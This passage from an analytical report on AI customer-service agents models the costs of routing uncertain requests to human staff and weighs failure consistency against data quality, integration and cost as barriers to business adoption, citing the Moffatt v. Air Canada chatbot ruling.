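One disadvantage of consistent failures is that they can happen all at once. Suppose an airline's agent fails on every weather cancellation and nothing else, and the airline hasn't noticed. If weather cancellations make up 5% of requests on an ordinary day and 40% during a storm, the failure rate will jump from 5% to 40% just when customers most need help. An agent that fails 5% of the time on every type of request would stay at 5%.

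### When it pays to send cases to people

If an agent can fail on any request, a company can try to catch the failures one at a time. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of 10,000 requests, and a confidence check flags 80% of the requests the agent would fail and 10% of those it would handle correctly. The check sends staff 1,350 requests, which include 400 of the 500 failures and 950 of the 9,500 successes. The agent handles the remaining 8,650 and fails on 100 of them, or 1.2%. The check has to run before the agent issues a refund or changes a booking.

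Whether this arrangement pays depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that an agent costs $0.50 per request and a staff member costs $5, that the agent starts on every request before the check, and that staff never make mistakes. The total costs for 10,000 requests are:

| Cost of one error | Agent alone | Agent with flagged cases sent to staff | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $7,500 | $12,250 | $50,000 |
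| $50 | $30,000 | $16,750 | $50,000 |
| $200 | $105,000 | $31,750 | $50,000 |
| $1,000 | $505,000 | $111,750 | $50,000 |

Using the agent alone is cheapest if an error costs less than about $17. Sending the flagged cases to staff is cheapest if an error costs between $17 and $382. Above $382, having staff handle every case is cheapest.

The last result assumes that staff make no errors. If they made errors on 2% of all requests, the combined arrangement would beat staff alone however much an error cost, because the agent fails on only 1.2% of the requests it keeps.

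The quality of the check matters just as much. If it flagged 1,350 requests at random, about 430 failures would remain, and the combined arrangement would never be the cheapest. The yes-or-no check in the example has a discrimination of 0.85, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.5's own confidence ratings on the airline tasks in the Princeton study.

The same figures show the cost of inconsistency. If the agent always failed on the same five types of request, the company could send those 500 requests straight to staff and would pay $7,250 in total, regardless of the cost per error. At $200 per error, an agent with the same pass@1 but unpredictable failures costs $24,500 more, even with the confidence check.

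A company can be liable for a single wrong answer from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer bought full-price tickets after a grandmother's death because the airline's chatbot said customers could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay about CA$812, including interest and fees. The case doesn't show whether the chatbot would have given the next customer the same answer.

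Few errors lead to a tribunal, and the calculation depends on the average cost of an error. If one error in a hundred costs $1,000 and the rest cost $5, the average is about $15, and using the agent alone is still the cheapest option in the example. But a company can often tell in advance which requests could lead to expensive errors. It can send those to people, as Lyft does with fraud and safety, even if it doesn't know how consistently the agent would handle them.

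Large companies still need to plan for many failures. At the volume Klarna reported for its first month, a 1% failure rate would mean 23,000 failed conversations.

### Consistency compared with data, integration and cost

Surveys of Salesforce's market cite data as an obstacle at least as often as the agents' behaviour. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reports that Agentforce was bringing in about $1.2 billion a year by August 2026. Yet in a survey by the investment bank TD Cowen, only a third of the partner firms that sell and install Salesforce's products saw strong interest in Agentforce, while more than half expected interest to come later. The survey identified customers' data and the agents' maturity as the two main obstacles. IBM also lists the availability and quality of data among the biggest barriers for Salesforce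 customers.

Preparing for an agent can take longer than building it. According to Lorica, the football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years combining its customer records and replacing fragmented systems before launching an agent to help fans. Even a perfectly consistent model would have needed those records. Similarly, Finnair's agent would need a way to change bookings before anyone could measure how consistently it did so.

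Data problems can also look like inconsistency. If a customer has two records with different addresses, an agent may use one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Removing the duplicate would make the agent more consistent without changing the model. "Product maturity" is just as ambiguous, because it could mean erratic behaviour, missing features or poor documentation.

Running costs seem to be a smaller obstacle. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that even the best models cost a negligible amount to run compared with the experts they assist. Customer-service staff usually cost less than doctors or senior engineers, so the saving may be smaller in customer service. Connecting systems and reviewing the agent's work can also cost much more than running the model.

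Inconsistency hasn't stopped companies from deploying agents. Klarna's assistant has handled millions of conversations, and CX Dive reports that the average number of agents per organisation in Salesforce's usage data nearly tripled between February 2025 and April 2026. Inconsistency more clearly affects what companies let agents do alone. Companies keep people or fixed code at the points where an error would be expensive, which protects them from both unpredictable agents and reliably wrong ones. Inconsistency may well be the main limit on unsupervised, high-stakes work, but it probably isn't the main limit on adoption.

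The evidence that error cascades hold back deployment is weaker still. The closest evidence is Pal and Hardebeck's report that small inconsistencies in the retailer's agent caused variation downstream, but they don't trace a failed request from its first mistake to the steps that depended on it. Salesforce's complaints about ignored instructions and distracted agents could equally describe single, unrelated errors.
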